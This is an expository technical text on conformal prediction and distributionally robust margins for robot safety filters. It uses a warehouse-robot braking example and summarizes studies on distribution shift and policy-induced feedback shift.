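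Incomplete sensor data add another term to the radius. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Boskos, Cortés and Martínez, 2021) considers many independent runs of the same linear system, observed through noisy sensors that measure only part of its state. An observer (an algorithm that uses the dynamics and the measurements) estimates the state in each run, and these estimates form the centre of the ambiguity set. The radius has one part for the limited number of runs, which shrinks as runs are added, and another for the estimation error, which remains unless the sensors or the observer improve. The paper also constructs sets that hold simultaneously over a whole horizon, which a filter needs if it plans several steps ahead. The method avoids the one-sample problem only if the process repeats or many copies of the system run at once.

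### Raising the level or adding to the value

When calibration and deployment conditions match, η is zero and the margin has to cover only sampling error. Long and colleagues compare how the two methods do this. Conformal prediction raises the quantile level, so the robot's engineers use the 95th score instead of the 90th. The robust method keeps the 90th score and adds θ to its value.

Moving up five places adds little to the margin if the highest scores lie close together, but it can add a great deal if they are far apart. A fixed θ adds the same amount in both cases. With many runs, the two margins have the same random variation and differ only in their average excess over the true quantile. The conformal excess depends on the density at that quantile, while the certified robust excess depends on the lowest density anywhere. Long and colleagues prove that the robust excess is therefore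 always larger.

A tuned radius can do better. Long and colleagues used radii of the form c/√n, with a different constant c for each distribution, and averaged the margins over 500 simulated calibration sets with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. They used the Hoeffding approximation to compute the conformal margins in this test. The table adds the expected margin from the exact binomial method.

| Score distribution | n | Conformal, exact | Conformal, Hoeffding | Robust, tuned | True 0.9-quantile |
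|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 10 | ∞ | ∞ | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| | 100 | 0.95 | ∞ | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Normal | 10 | ∞ | ∞ | 2.25 | 1.28 |
| | 100 | 1.68 | ∞ | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| | 1,000 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| Exponential | 10 | ∞ | ∞ | 3.75 | 2.30 |
| | 100 | 3.10 | ∞ | 2.86 | 2.30 |
| | 1,000 | 2.47 | 2.80 | 2.48 | 2.30 |

Long and colleagues conclude that a tuned robust margin has the advantage with small samples and with heavier tails. The advantage is narrower against the exact conformal method. With 10 runs, only the robust method gives a finite margin. With 100 runs, the robust margin is smaller for the normal and exponential distributions but larger for the uniform one. With 1,000 runs, the exact conformal margin is about equal or smaller in every case. The exponential distribution has the heaviest tail in the test but is light-tailed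 by Long and colleagues' own definition, so these simulations do not test truly heavy tails.

The small-sample advantage also depends on information a designer would not have. In the simulations, the margins met the two-level guarantee with the constant c set to 1 for the uniform distribution, 4 for the normal and 6 for the exponential. With 10 real runs, c = 1 adds 0.32 to the margin and c = 6 adds 1.90, and a designer could hardly tell from the data which is right. For the normal and exponential distributions, no finite W∞ radius can contain the true distribution, because scores have no upper limit but any recorded sample has a largest score. A certified radius does not help with small samples either. With 10 runs from the uniform distribution, θ is 0.43, which would usually put the margin above the largest possible score.

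Long and colleagues also tested the methods on real data, with 1,000 calibration runs and α = β = 0.1. For the image classifier, the margin determines how many of 1,000 possible labels the system keeps as plausible. The exact conformal method kept 2.0 labels on average and reached the required coverage in 90.4 percent of trials. With a radius of 0.02, the robust method kept 2.3 labels and reached the required coverage in 90.6 percent of trials. A radius of 0.03 raised that rate to 96.5 percent, but in 6 percent of trials the system kept all 1,000 labels because the added radius had pushed the margin above 1, the maximum possible score.

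Distances have no such ceiling, and the methods performed almost equally when the score was the error in predicting a vehicle's position six seconds ahead. The exact conformal margin averaged 24.8 metres and reached the required coverage in 89.0 percent of trials. This is just under the 90 percent target, which is consistent with a method that has no slack. With a robust radius of one metre, the margin averaged 24.9 metres and reached the required coverage in 92.9 percent of trials.

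Long and colleagues recommend conformal prediction when conditions match, and the robust method when there are too few runs for a finite conformal margin or when coverage must hold over a whole ambiguity set. If each emergency-stop run takes a robot only a few minutes, recording 29 stops is easier than justifying an ambiguity radius for 10 stops.

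## Conformal margins for a shift of bounded size

Designers can also adapt a conformal margin to a shift if they know something about the shift in advance. One method reweights each recorded run, which requires knowing the ratio of each situation's frequency in deployment to its frequency in calibration. The other methods set the margin for the worst shift within a size limit, so designers need to know only that limit.

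### Reweighting the recorded runs

Suppose 10 percent of the warehouse robot's emergency stops have been on wet floors, and a move to a cold store will raise that share to 50 percent. Ten of the 99 recorded stops were on wet floors, and these had the ten longest overruns, 90 to 99 centimetres. In the true distribution, overruns are uniform between 0 and 90 centimetres on dry floors and between 90 and 100 on wet ones. The conformal margin of 90 centimetres therefore covers every stop on a dry floor and none on a wet one, so the move reduces its coverage from 90 to 50 percent.

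If the robot stops on a wet floor just as it did before, this is a covariate shift. The ten wet runs are still good evidence, but there are too few of them. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the imbalance by giving a run in situation x the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

A wet run gets weight 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a dry run gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The deployment run gets a weight by the same rule. Its score is still unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The margin r is the smallest value for which the scores at or below r carry at least a fraction 1 − α of the total weight.

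For a stop on a dry floor, the total weight is 10 × 5 + 89 × 0.56 + 0.56 = 100, so at most 10 units may lie above the margin. The infinite score and the 99-centimetre overrun have a combined weight of 5.6. Adding the 98-centimetre overrun would bring this to 10.6, so the margin is 98 centimetres. The margin for a wet floor is the same. Ninety-eight centimetres is also the true 0.9-quantile in the cold store, where half of all stops are on wet floors and a fifth of those overrun by more than 98 centimetres.

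The proof adapts the rank argument. If we mix the deployment run with the 99 recorded ones, then under exchangeability each of the 100 is equally likely to be the deployment run. Under the covariate shift, each run's probability is proportional to its weight, so any given wet run is nine times as likely as any given dry one to be the deployment run. The rest of the argument uses weights in place of counts.

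After reweighting, a few runs determine most of the result. Tibshirani and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for the effective number of runs, (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 36 for the robot's 99. Coverage will therefore vary more from one calibration set to another. If only one of the 99 stops had been on a wet floor and the share of wet floors rose from 1 to 50 percent, a wet run would have weight 50. For a new stop on a wet floor, the infinite score would carry a third of the total weight, so the margin would be infinite and the filter would veto every command there. If the calibration distribution had no wet floors, the ratio would not exist.

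In an experiment on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, Tibshirani and colleagues calibrated on a quarter of the data and resampled the test data so that certain values of two input variables became more common. Over 5,000 repetitions with a 90 percent coverage target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the shifted test data on average, and the weighted version covered 90.8 percent. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

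Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, but they can do this from records of the situations alone, without making a single emergency stop. If 50 of 100 moisture readings from the cold store are wet, the true share is probably between 40 and 60 percent. Over that range the correct margin only varies from 97.5 to 98.3 centimetres, so a rough estimate is good enough. It is much harder to estimate the ratio when the situation is a camera image with thousands of pixels. (When the shift comes from changing a controller whose action probabilities are known, engineers can compute the weights.)

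Reweighting cannot correct for a change in what happens on wet floors. If a new cleaning fluid lengthens every wet overrun by 10 centimetres, wet overruns lie between 100 and 110 centimetres, and the reweighted margin covers none of them. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) repeat an argument that pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially when unobserved factors affect the outcome. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) recommends treating the two kinds of change separately, because a single worst-case allowance for both is inefficient. The robot's engineers could do this by reweighting for the wetter floors and then adding 10 centimetres for the fluid, which gives a margin of 108 centimetres.

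### How much coverage an unknown shift can cost

Engineers who don't know the weights can still limit the damage if they know roughly how far apart the old and new distributions are. The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest fraction of the probability that has to move to turn one into the other, however far it moves. In the cold store, 40 percent of the stops move from dry floors to wet ones, so the distance is 0.4.

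Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that requires no assumption about the data:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the full list of n + 1 scores and the same list with run i and the deployment run swapped. The designer chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each run, and w̃ᵢ is wᵢ/(1 + Σw). Unlike the likelihood ratios above, these weights must be fixed before seeing the data. Equal weights of 1 give ordinary conformal prediction. If the runs are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weighted margin keeps its full coverage. Barber and colleagues point out that likelihood-ratio weighting has no such guarantee when it corrects for a shift that did not happen.

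For independent runs, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the distance between the distributions of the two scores. In the cold store, where t = 0.4, this guarantees only 27 percent coverage, although actual coverage is 50 percent. When all the recorded runs come from one distribution, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound, because moving 40 percent of the probability can reduce coverage by at most 40 percentage points, from 90 to 50.

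The general bound is more useful when conditions drift, so that every recorded run comes from a slightly different distribution. Suppose two overruns recorded t stops apart have distributions at most 0.001t apart. If the robot's 99 stops are weighted equally, coverage could fall by up to 9.9 percentage points. If each stop instead gets 5 percent less weight than the one after it, the maximum loss is 3.7 points, and the engineers can restore the 90 percent guarantee by aiming for 93.7 percent. Such weights do not help after a sudden change, such as polishing the floor, because all the stops recorded before it are equally outdated.

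Barber and colleagues emphasise that the distances are between scores, not raw data. If the warehouse owner repaints the walls, every camera image changes and the distance between old and new images is close to 1. But if the robot stops as before and its model ignores the colour of the walls, the distance between old and new scores is zero.

### The worst shift of a given divergence

Cauchois and colleagues compute the margin for the worst shift in an ambiguity set. They measure the size of a shift by its f-divergence, which reflects how unevenly the shift multiplies probabilities. If the shift multiplies the probability of a score by L, the f-divergence is the average of f(L) under the calibration distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. A common choice, f(L) = ½(L − 1)², gives the χ²-divergence. In the cold store, L is 5 for a tenth of the stops and 0.56 for the rest, so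 the divergence is about 0.89.

For a fixed margin, only two outcomes matter, a score within the margin or a score above it. This reduces the search over all distributions to a problem with one unknown. If the margin covers a fraction b of the calibration distribution, the worst shift with χ²-divergence at most c lowers its coverage to

g(b) = b − √(2c·b(1 − b)),

or to zero if this is negative. The designer finds the b for which g(b) = 1 − α and uses the score of rank b(n + 1), rounded up. The worst-case margin is thus an ordinary conformal margin at a higher level, and the level does not depend on the score distribution.

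If wet floors rose only from 10 to 15 percent of stops, the divergence would be 0.014 and b would be 94 percent, so the 94th score would be enough. For the rise to 50 percent, b is 99.5 percent, which requires at least 196 stops, whereas reweighting required only the 98th of 99 scores. The worst-case margin is much larger because it must also cover other shifts with the same divergence, including one that makes the longest half percent of overruns about 20 times as common.

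The divergence between two score distributions is never larger than the divergence between the distributions of the underlying data. A designer can therefore bound the shift in whole trajectories and apply the same bound to the scores. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses this approach to predict, while a system is running, whether it will violate a formal specification. It also gives the formula for total variation, where a shift of size ρ lowers coverage from b to b − ρ.

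Like the Kullback–Leibler sets mentioned earlier, a χ² set contains only distributions that reweight scores that were already possible. If a polished floor makes some overruns exceed one metre for the first time, the set excludes the new distribution, even if no single stop has changed much.

### Small changes everywhere and large changes in a few runs

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use an ambiguity set with two parameters, η and ρ. A shift belongs to the set if it moves at most a fraction ρ of the runs by more than η, and it may move those runs to any value. The set reduces to the W∞ ambiguity set when ρ = 0 and to the total variation set when η = 0.

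The worst-case margin has a simple form. The shift does most harm by raising every score by η and then moving a fraction ρ of the runs from just inside the margin to somewhere beyond it. A margin r that covers a fraction F(r) of the calibration distribution therefore covers at least F(r − η) − ρ of the shifted one. To keep this at 1 − α, the designer raises the quantile level by ρ and then adds η to the result. With n calibration runs, the margin is

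r = (the k-th smallest score) + η, where k = ⌈(1 − α + ρ)(n + 1)⌉.

Long and colleagues extend this result to the two-level guarantee. They use Hoeffding's inequality, but the exact binomial count also works if the designer replaces α with α − ρ. The table gives the robot's margins in metres for α = 0.1 and the original 99 stops. The margins in the last column use the exact count with β = 0.05.

| Shift allowed | Marginal | Two-level |
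|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| ρ = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| η = 0.20 m | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.20 m | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| ρ = 0.09 | 0.99 | ∞ |
| ρ = 0.10 | ∞ | ∞ |

With ρ = 0.05, the shift could turn 5 percent of all stops from covered into uncovered, so the margin has to cover 95 percent of stops under the old conditions. The 95th score achieves this, though a simplified formula that Aolaritei and colleagues also give would use the 96th. The robot needs only five more centimetres of margin whether an oil patch lengthens that 5 percent of stops by one metre or fifty, because a stop beyond the margin counts as one failure however long it is.

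Above ρ = 0.09, the rule sets the margin at the 100th of 99 scores, which does not exist, so the margin is infinite. A finite margin requires at least 1/(α − ρ) − 1 runs, which is 199 for ρ = 0.095. Once ρ reaches α, no number of runs is enough, because the shift could account for the entire allowed failure probability and the margin would have to cover all the remaining stops. The only options are then to accept a higher failure probability or find a smaller ρ.

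A designer may know how much the physical conditions can change but not how much the scores can. Aolaritei and colleagues convert the first bound into the second with a Lipschitz constant L, as in DRS-gatekeeper. A shift in the data with parameters ε and ρ becomes a shift in the scores with parameters η = Lε and ρ. Suppose the robot never drives faster than 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Its braking distance, v²/4, changes by at most one metre for each metre per second of change in speed. A worn speed sensor that is wrong by up to 0.2 metres per second therefore contributes at most 0.2 metres to η.

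Such constants can be very loose for neural networks. In tests on handwritten digits and photographs, Aolaritei and colleagues added random noise to every pixel and gave a known fraction of the test images the wrong label. They set ρ to that fraction. Their estimate of L from the data was too conservative, so they used L = 2 because it worked. The robust sets kept their 90 percent coverage at all three noise levels, while ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the noise increased. A χ² set did as well on the photographs but kept more labels on the digits, and the researchers had to tune its radius separately for each noise level.

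They also tried photographs from wildlife cameras, calibrating on one group of cameras and testing on others. The best pairs of η and ρ reached 90 percent coverage while keeping about 7 of 182 possible labels. This result shows that the set can describe a natural shift. But they found those pairs by measuring coverage on the new cameras, and someone installing a camera in a new forest would not have those measurements.

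### Blurred photographs and turning cars

Long and colleagues compared conformal and robust margins under two kinds of shift, with α = β = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration runs per trial. They used the Hoeffding approximation for the conformal two-level margins.

They first calibrated an image classifier on clean photographs and tested it on 49,000 corrupted ones, with noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. With noise, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 87 percent at the mildest level to 50 percent at the strongest. For the two-parameter set they used η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, chosen so that the marginal method would reach 90 percent coverage at the mildest level.

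Under mild motion blur, the marginal method had an average coverage of 90.7 percent, but only 74.5 percent of calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90 percent. The two-level conformal method reached that level with every calibration set, but it kept a median of 6.8 labels instead of 2.5. The robust method reached it with 98 percent of calibration sets, but in 34 percent of trials it kept all 1,000 labels because the added radius again pushed the margin above the maximum score. At higher severities, every method lost coverage because the shift exceeded the fixed allowance.

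The second test is closer to a safety filter. The score was again the error in a six-second prediction of a vehicle's position, assuming constant speed and heading. When Long and colleagues calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, the 0.9-quantile of the error barely changed, from 23.9 to 23.7 metres. When they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones, it rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres. Likelihood-ratio weights could not have helped, because the calibration data contained no turning vehicles. The table gives the averages over 1,000 trials.

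| Method | Shift allowed | Coverage | Calibration sets with at least 90% coverage | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, marginal | none | 66.9% | 0% | 20.3 m |
| Conformal, two-level | η = 8 m | 91.8% | 96.6% | 31.1 m |
| Robust | η = 8 m | 92.3% | 99.1% | 31.5 m |
| Conformal, marginal | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2 m |
| Conformal, two-level | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 96.9% | 100% | 36.7 m |
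| Robust | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 94.1% | 99.9% | 33.1 m |

All the adjusted margins reached the target on average, but an allowance of 8 metres was too small. The W∞ distance between two score distributions is at least the difference between their 0.9-quantiles, which is 9.5 metres here. The two-level conformal method succeeded because the Hoeffding approximation had raised the margin from 20.3 to 23.1 metres before the 8 metres were added. Adding 8 metres to the ordinary conformal margin would have given 28.3 metres, less than the 29.7 required. The result is therefore stronger evidence that cautious approximations leave slack than that designers can choose η well.

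The parameters η and ρ are partly interchangeable. Long and colleagues found that every combination with just enough marginal coverage for the turning vehicles gave a margin of 30 to 31 metres. For the image classifier, whose scores cluster near their upper limit, the number of labels grew much faster with η than with ρ. A designer whose scores cluster this way should keep η small and allow for the shift mostly through ρ.

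### Generating calibration runs for the current conditions

A fixed allowance has to cover the most extreme conditions the designer expects, even on an ordinary day. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce it by producing new calibration data for the conditions that the system observes. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, indicates which distribution currently applies. Their planner steers a vehicle among other moving agents and works as follows:

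1. Before deployment, train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, on prediction errors from several environments.
2. During deployment, measure the indicator and have the model generate several hundred prediction errors for that value.
3. Compute a conformal margin from the generated errors, scoring each run by its largest error over all agents and times, scaled by the typical error.
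4. Add an allowance for the difference between generated and real errors.
5. Plan a path that stays outside the resulting regions around the other agents, and repeat from the next position.

The model can easily generate many runs, so sampling error almost disappears. The allowance in step 4 instead covers the risk that the model may generate errors that are too small. If the regions are valid and the planner finds a permitted path at every step, the whole trip is free of collisions with probability at least 1 − α.

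Rahaman and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other agents. They created ten environments in which the other agents headed for progressively different lateral positions, and trained the diffusion model on every second one. The indicator was the agents' average sideways speed during a short observation period. They compared margins from fixed calibration data, margins from generated data without an allowance, and two versions with an allowance, all with α = 0.1.

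When the planner never revised its initial path, fixed calibration led to frequent collisions, and generated data without an allowance for the generator's mistakes led to some. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions, even where the regions failed to cover the other agents. Both versions with the allowance reached 90 percent coverage in all ten environments and had almost no collisions. This suggests that matching the calibration data to current conditions is not enough without the allowance.

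One of the two allowances is based on an estimate of the W∞ distance from a few real runs in the new environment, and the guarantee does not account for the error in that estimate. The other uses a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error, but that bound limits the W₂ distance (the root-mean-square movement), and the correction requires a limit on the W∞ distance (the largest movement). If one run in a hundred moves by a metre and the rest don't move, the W₂ distance is 0.1 metres and the W∞ distance is one metre. The conformal theorem therefore does not explain the second allowance's high coverage in experiments.

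For an environment without any real runs, Rahaman and colleagues propose pooling data from the most similar known environments. Four of the five environments they left out of training lie between two that they included, so the tests mostly measure interpolation. The indicator would also have to reflect the change, and sideways speed doesn't show whether drivers have started to brake later. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, planning took less than half a second per step, but each simulation step lasted an eighth of a second, so the planner may be too slow to run at that rate.

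### Where η and ρ can come from

Calibration data alone cannot determine η or ρ, because stops on the old floor are the same whether or not the owner later polishes it. Long and colleagues call it an open problem to estimate the allowance from data and include the estimation error in the guarantee.

Assuming zero shift is rarely safe either. Cauchois and colleagues cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image collections by following the original procedures. Published models lost 3 to 15 percent of their accuracy on one new test set and more than 11 percent on the other. Cauchois and colleagues offer methods, which they describe as well motivated but heuristic, for estimating how much future shift is plausible.

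Runs from the new conditions are the most direct evidence. If the engineers can make 29 emergency stops on the polished floor, they can use the longest overrun as a two-level margin and don't need η. With fewer stops, they may discover that a margin is too small, but they can't confirm that it is large enough. If 20 stops on the new floor all stay within the old margin, the failure probability could still be as high as 13.9 percent at 95 percent confidence.

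The engineers can also use new runs to measure the shift. They could repeat each stop at the same speed and load on a polished and an unpolished test floor. After 59 such pairs, drawn at random from normal operation, they could set η to the largest difference they saw. With 95 percent confidence, at most 5 percent of stops would change by more than that, so they could set ρ to 0.05. This method takes twice as many stops on polish as direct recalibration. It makes sense for a company that can test a polish once and apply the result in many warehouses, provided the polish acts on their floors as it does on the test floor.

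A simulator can produce such pairs with almost no effort. Engineers can rerun a thousand recorded stops with 10 percent less friction and see how much each overrun changes. They learn the effect of a given change in friction, but they still have to find out how much friction will change. If the simulator misjudges the change in an overrun by up to 5 centimetres, η should include those 5 centimetres.

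Physical limits can fill that gap. The length of a slide is inversely proportional to friction, so if the supplier guarantees that the polish reduces friction by no more than 9 percent, slides of up to two metres grow by at most 20 centimetres. The engineers can therefore set η to 0.20 metres, which gives a marginal margin of 1.10 metres. If inspections also keep spills to places where at most 5 percent of emergency stops happen, the engineers can set ρ to 0.05 without knowing how slippery a spill might be. The resulting margin of 1.15 metres covers both polish and spills. It does not cover worn brakes or a heavier load, which the engineers would have to think of and allow for by enlarging η.

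## Shifts caused by the filter itself

Installing a margin changes the policy, which can change the robot's errors even if the warehouse stays the same. If the engineers then record new stops and recompute the margin, the policy changes again.

A conformal margin is calibrated on runs recorded under one policy, but using the margin in the filter changes the policy and therefore the distribution of runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a circular dependence. The resulting policy-induced shift breaks exchangeability without any outside change, and recording more runs under the old policy does not help. An earlier method by Hsu and Tsukamoto installed the conformal margin directly in a barrier filter, and its guarantee fails for this reason.

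The physics stays the same, so a given action in a given state still leads to the same error, and the change is in that sense a covariate shift. Unusually, the new distribution of states and actions depends on the calibration data, because the data determine the margin. Statisticians call this feedback covariate shift. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, credit a 2022 paper on biomolecular design with the first formal treatment. In that field, laboratories use a model trained on measured molecules to choose which molecules to measure next.

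### A margin that makes every run unsafe

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. The state is a number x, and safety means x ≥ 0. In the model, the velocity of x equals the action u. The true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the system moves in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. The model's error is (2 + x)|u|.

Each calibration run starts at a random x between 0 and 1 and applies a constant action of −0.3 for T = 2 seconds. The model predicts that this action will move x towards the boundary, but it actually moves x away, so every calibration run is safe. The scores are uniform between 0.85 and 1.39, and their 0.9-quantile is 1.34. This is the exact quantile, so sampling error does not affect what follows.

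The designer now uses r = 1.34 in a barrier filter with γ = 0.5 and keeps −0.3 as the nominal action. The barrier inequality becomes u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The nominal action violates this inequality at every starting state, so the filter replaces it with an action between 0.84 and 1.34. The model predicts that such an action will push x away from the boundary, but it actually pushes x out of the safe set within 0.63 seconds in every run.

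| | Calibration policy | Filter with r = 1.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial action | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| Initial true velocity | 0.3 to 0.6 | −1.69 to −1.34 |
| Scores | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
| Safe runs | 100% | 0% |

A larger margin does harm here because the filter responds to uncertainty with larger actions, which increase the error. At the boundary, a margin of r requires an action of at least r, which causes an error of at least 2r. Raising the margin to 2.73 to cover the new scores would double the errors again. With these numbers, no margin covers 90 percent of the errors it causes.

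With a margin of zero, the same filter would have kept every run safe, weakening the nominal action near the boundary without reversing it. With a positive margin, any run that starts below x = 2r moves towards the boundary, so the danger zone grows with the margin.

The example is extreme, since an engineer who watched a single run would see the system move the wrong way, even though the score records only the size of the error. But corrections can also enlarge errors when the system moves in the right direction. Suppose a cart moves in the commanded direction at 60 percent of the commanded speed. At the wall, a margin of r results in a commanded speed of r and an error of 0.4r, which the margin covers. Whether a margin can cover the error it causes depends on which grows faster.

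### Adding the effect of the update to the margin

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a remedy based on adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and co-authors published in 2022. This method gives a margin that still holds if every score rises by up to a known amount. Here the increase would come from the designer's own change of policy.

If switching from the old policy to the new one can raise the score by at most η from any given starting state, a margin of q + η has at least the coverage under the new policy that q had under the old one.

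The difficulty is that η depends on the new policy, which depends on the new margin, which includes η. Let the sensitivity κ be a number such that changing the margin by one unit changes the score of any run by at most κ units. If the current margin is r₀ and the calibrated score from runs under that margin is q, the new margin is the smallest r for which

r ≥ q + κ|r − r₀|.

When κ is below 1, the solution is

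r = (q − κr₀)/(1 − κ) if q ≥ r₀, and r = (q + κr₀)/(1 + κ) if q < r₀.

Suppose the warehouse robot made its 99 stops with a provisional margin of 60 centimetres. The two-level method gives q = 95 centimetres, the 95th score. If κ = 0.2, the new margin is (95 − 12)/0.8, or about 104 centimetres. This exceeds q by about 9 centimetres, a fifth of the increase from 60 to 104.

The engineers install this margin and record another 99 stops. If the 95th score is now 97 centimetres, the next margin is (97 + 0.2 × 103.75)/1.2, or about 98 centimetres. Each round of recording and updating is an episode. As the margin settles, successive policies become more alike and the allowance shrinks. But with κ = 0.8, the first update would have given a margin of 235 centimetres. If κ is 1 or more, the inequality might have no solution.

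The two-level guarantee applies to each episode separately and does not automatically extend to the whole series. With β = 0.05, the allowed probabilities of an unlucky calibration set add up to 1 after 20 episodes. To keep that sum at 0.05, a designer would have to set β to 0.0025 in each episode.

The first policy does not have to be safe, so the method can start from almost any margin. That makes it easy to begin in a simulator, but on a real robot the engineers would have to accept any accidents in the first episode.

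### When the margin settles

The ideal margin, r*, equals the (1 − α)-quantile of the scores that it produces itself. In the one-dimensional example no such margin exists. When κ is below 1, there can be at most one, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues show how the distance from it changes between episodes:

new distance ≤ (2κ/(1 − κ)) × old distance + (estimation error)/(1 − κ).

The estimation error is the gap between q and the true quantile under the current policy. The factor is 2κ because a wrong margin shifts the quantile by up to κ times the old distance, and the allowance for the update can add up to the same amount. Apart from estimation error, the distance is certain to shrink only if 2κ/(1 − κ) < 1, which means κ < 1/3.

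Even when κ is below 1/3, the margin can stay far from the ideal if κ is close to that limit. If the estimation error never exceeds 3 centimetres, the margin eventually stays within 3/(1 − 3κ) centimetres of the ideal. This bound is 7.5 centimetres for κ = 0.2 and 30 centimetres for κ = 0.3. If κ lies between 1/3 and 1, the coverage guarantee still holds for each episode, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the margin will settle.

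A designer can rarely count on a small κ, because the proven bound grows exponentially with the length of the run. Two runs that start together under slightly different policies drift apart, and the controllers then respond to different states, which can drive the runs further apart. The bound on κ contains the factor

exp(ΛT) − 1,

where Λ measures how strongly the true velocity can change with the state, including the controller's response. If Λ is 1 per second, this factor is about 6 for a run of 2 seconds and 147 for a run of 5.

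The bound depends on the strength of the controller's response but not its direction. In one of the paper's simulations, a vehicle heads for a goal for 12 seconds at a speed proportional to its distance from the goal. This steering alone makes Λ at least 0.6 per second and the exponential factor more than 1,300, even though steering towards a common goal in open space brings runs together. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too cautious over long horizons. They suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, which adds the estimate's failure probability to β.

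### How the episodic filters performed

The case studies used κ = 0.3 for the vehicle in a maze of 17 round obstacles, 0.8 for a pendulum that the controller must bring upright, and 0.6 for a simulated quadcopter. The exponential bound cannot give a value as low as 0.3 for the maze, so the experiments test the update rule with a chosen sensitivity rather than one derived from the bound. The pendulum and quadcopter values also exceed the convergence theorem's limit of 1/3.

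The table shows results from the last episode of the pendulum and maze studies, both with α = 0.1. It compares using no margin, calibrating once, recalibrating without an allowance for the change of policy, and recalibrating with one. Success means stability in the pendulum study and staying out of the safety zones around the obstacles in the maze study.

| | No margin | Calibrated once | Recalibrated | Recalibrated with allowance |
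|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, margin | 0 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.528 |
| Pendulum, coverage | 0% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum, success | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, margin | 0 | 2.25 | 2.34 | 2.38 |
| Maze, coverage | 0% | 66.8% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| Maze, success | 26.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the maze, only the full method met the 90 percent coverage target. All three methods with a margin still kept every run safe, because an error larger than the margin does not necessarily cause a collision. The results therefore show that the allowance restores coverage, but not that it prevented any accidents.

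Part of the high coverage comes from the paper's cautious formula, which uses Hoeffding's inequality. With 200 calibration runs and β = 0.05, it selects the 198th score, while the exact binomial count would select the 188th. Recalibration without the allowance started from the same high rank and still fell short in the maze, so the cautious formula does not explain the whole difference. In theory, both recalibrating rules should settle at the same margin, because the allowance vanishes once the margin stops changing. The gap in the last episode suggests that the rule without the allowance had not settled, or that its last calibration set was unrepresentative by chance.

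In the quadcopter experiment, the policy-induced shift went in the opposite direction. The quadcopter had to fly through a corridor between columns, but at the initial margin of 2 it avoided the corridor entirely. Large margins made it brake and turn sharply, which increased the errors of a model that ignored damping. A single calibration under this cautious filter gave a margin of 0.671, and the quadcopter entered the corridor and got stuck. Repeated updates lowered the margin enough for it to reach the goal while keeping the required distance from the columns. Calibrating only once may therefore preserve the errors of an overcautious filter.

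### Planning among agents that react

Changing the policy can also change how other people behave. If a self-driving car drives closer to a pedestrian, the pedestrian may step aside, and a prediction that was accurate when the car kept farther away becomes wrong. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) developed the episodic method for this problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* and later applied it to barrier filters.

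The car follows a plan, a fixed list of actions for the whole run, and must stay outside a disc of radius r around the pedestrian's predicted position at each step. The score of a run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. After each episode, the method adds the greatest distance that the new plan could move the pedestrian from the old path to the calibrated score. The formula for r is the same as for the barrier filter. The paper also gives a less cautious version that uses the actual change in the plan to search for the smallest r, which requires solving the planning problem many times.

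Unlike the barrier version, the planning method must start from a safe radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the car might follow. On a public road, this is better than running a first episode with unknown risk, provided the car can still find a plan with a radius that large.

In their simulation, the pedestrian moves away from the car more strongly as it gets closer, but the predictor ignores this reaction. Each episode had 1,000 runs and a 90 percent coverage target. With the allowance, coverage stayed at or above the target while the radius shrank from its cautious start to about 0.78. Without it, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered only when the radius settled. Coverage fell because the radius was calibrated on runs in which the car kept its distance and the pedestrian hardly reacted. The resulting small radius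 let the car drive closer, and the pedestrian then left the predicted path.

Two methods that never recalibrated used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also collapsed. Their planning costs were lower, so a designer who looked only at performance might choose them.

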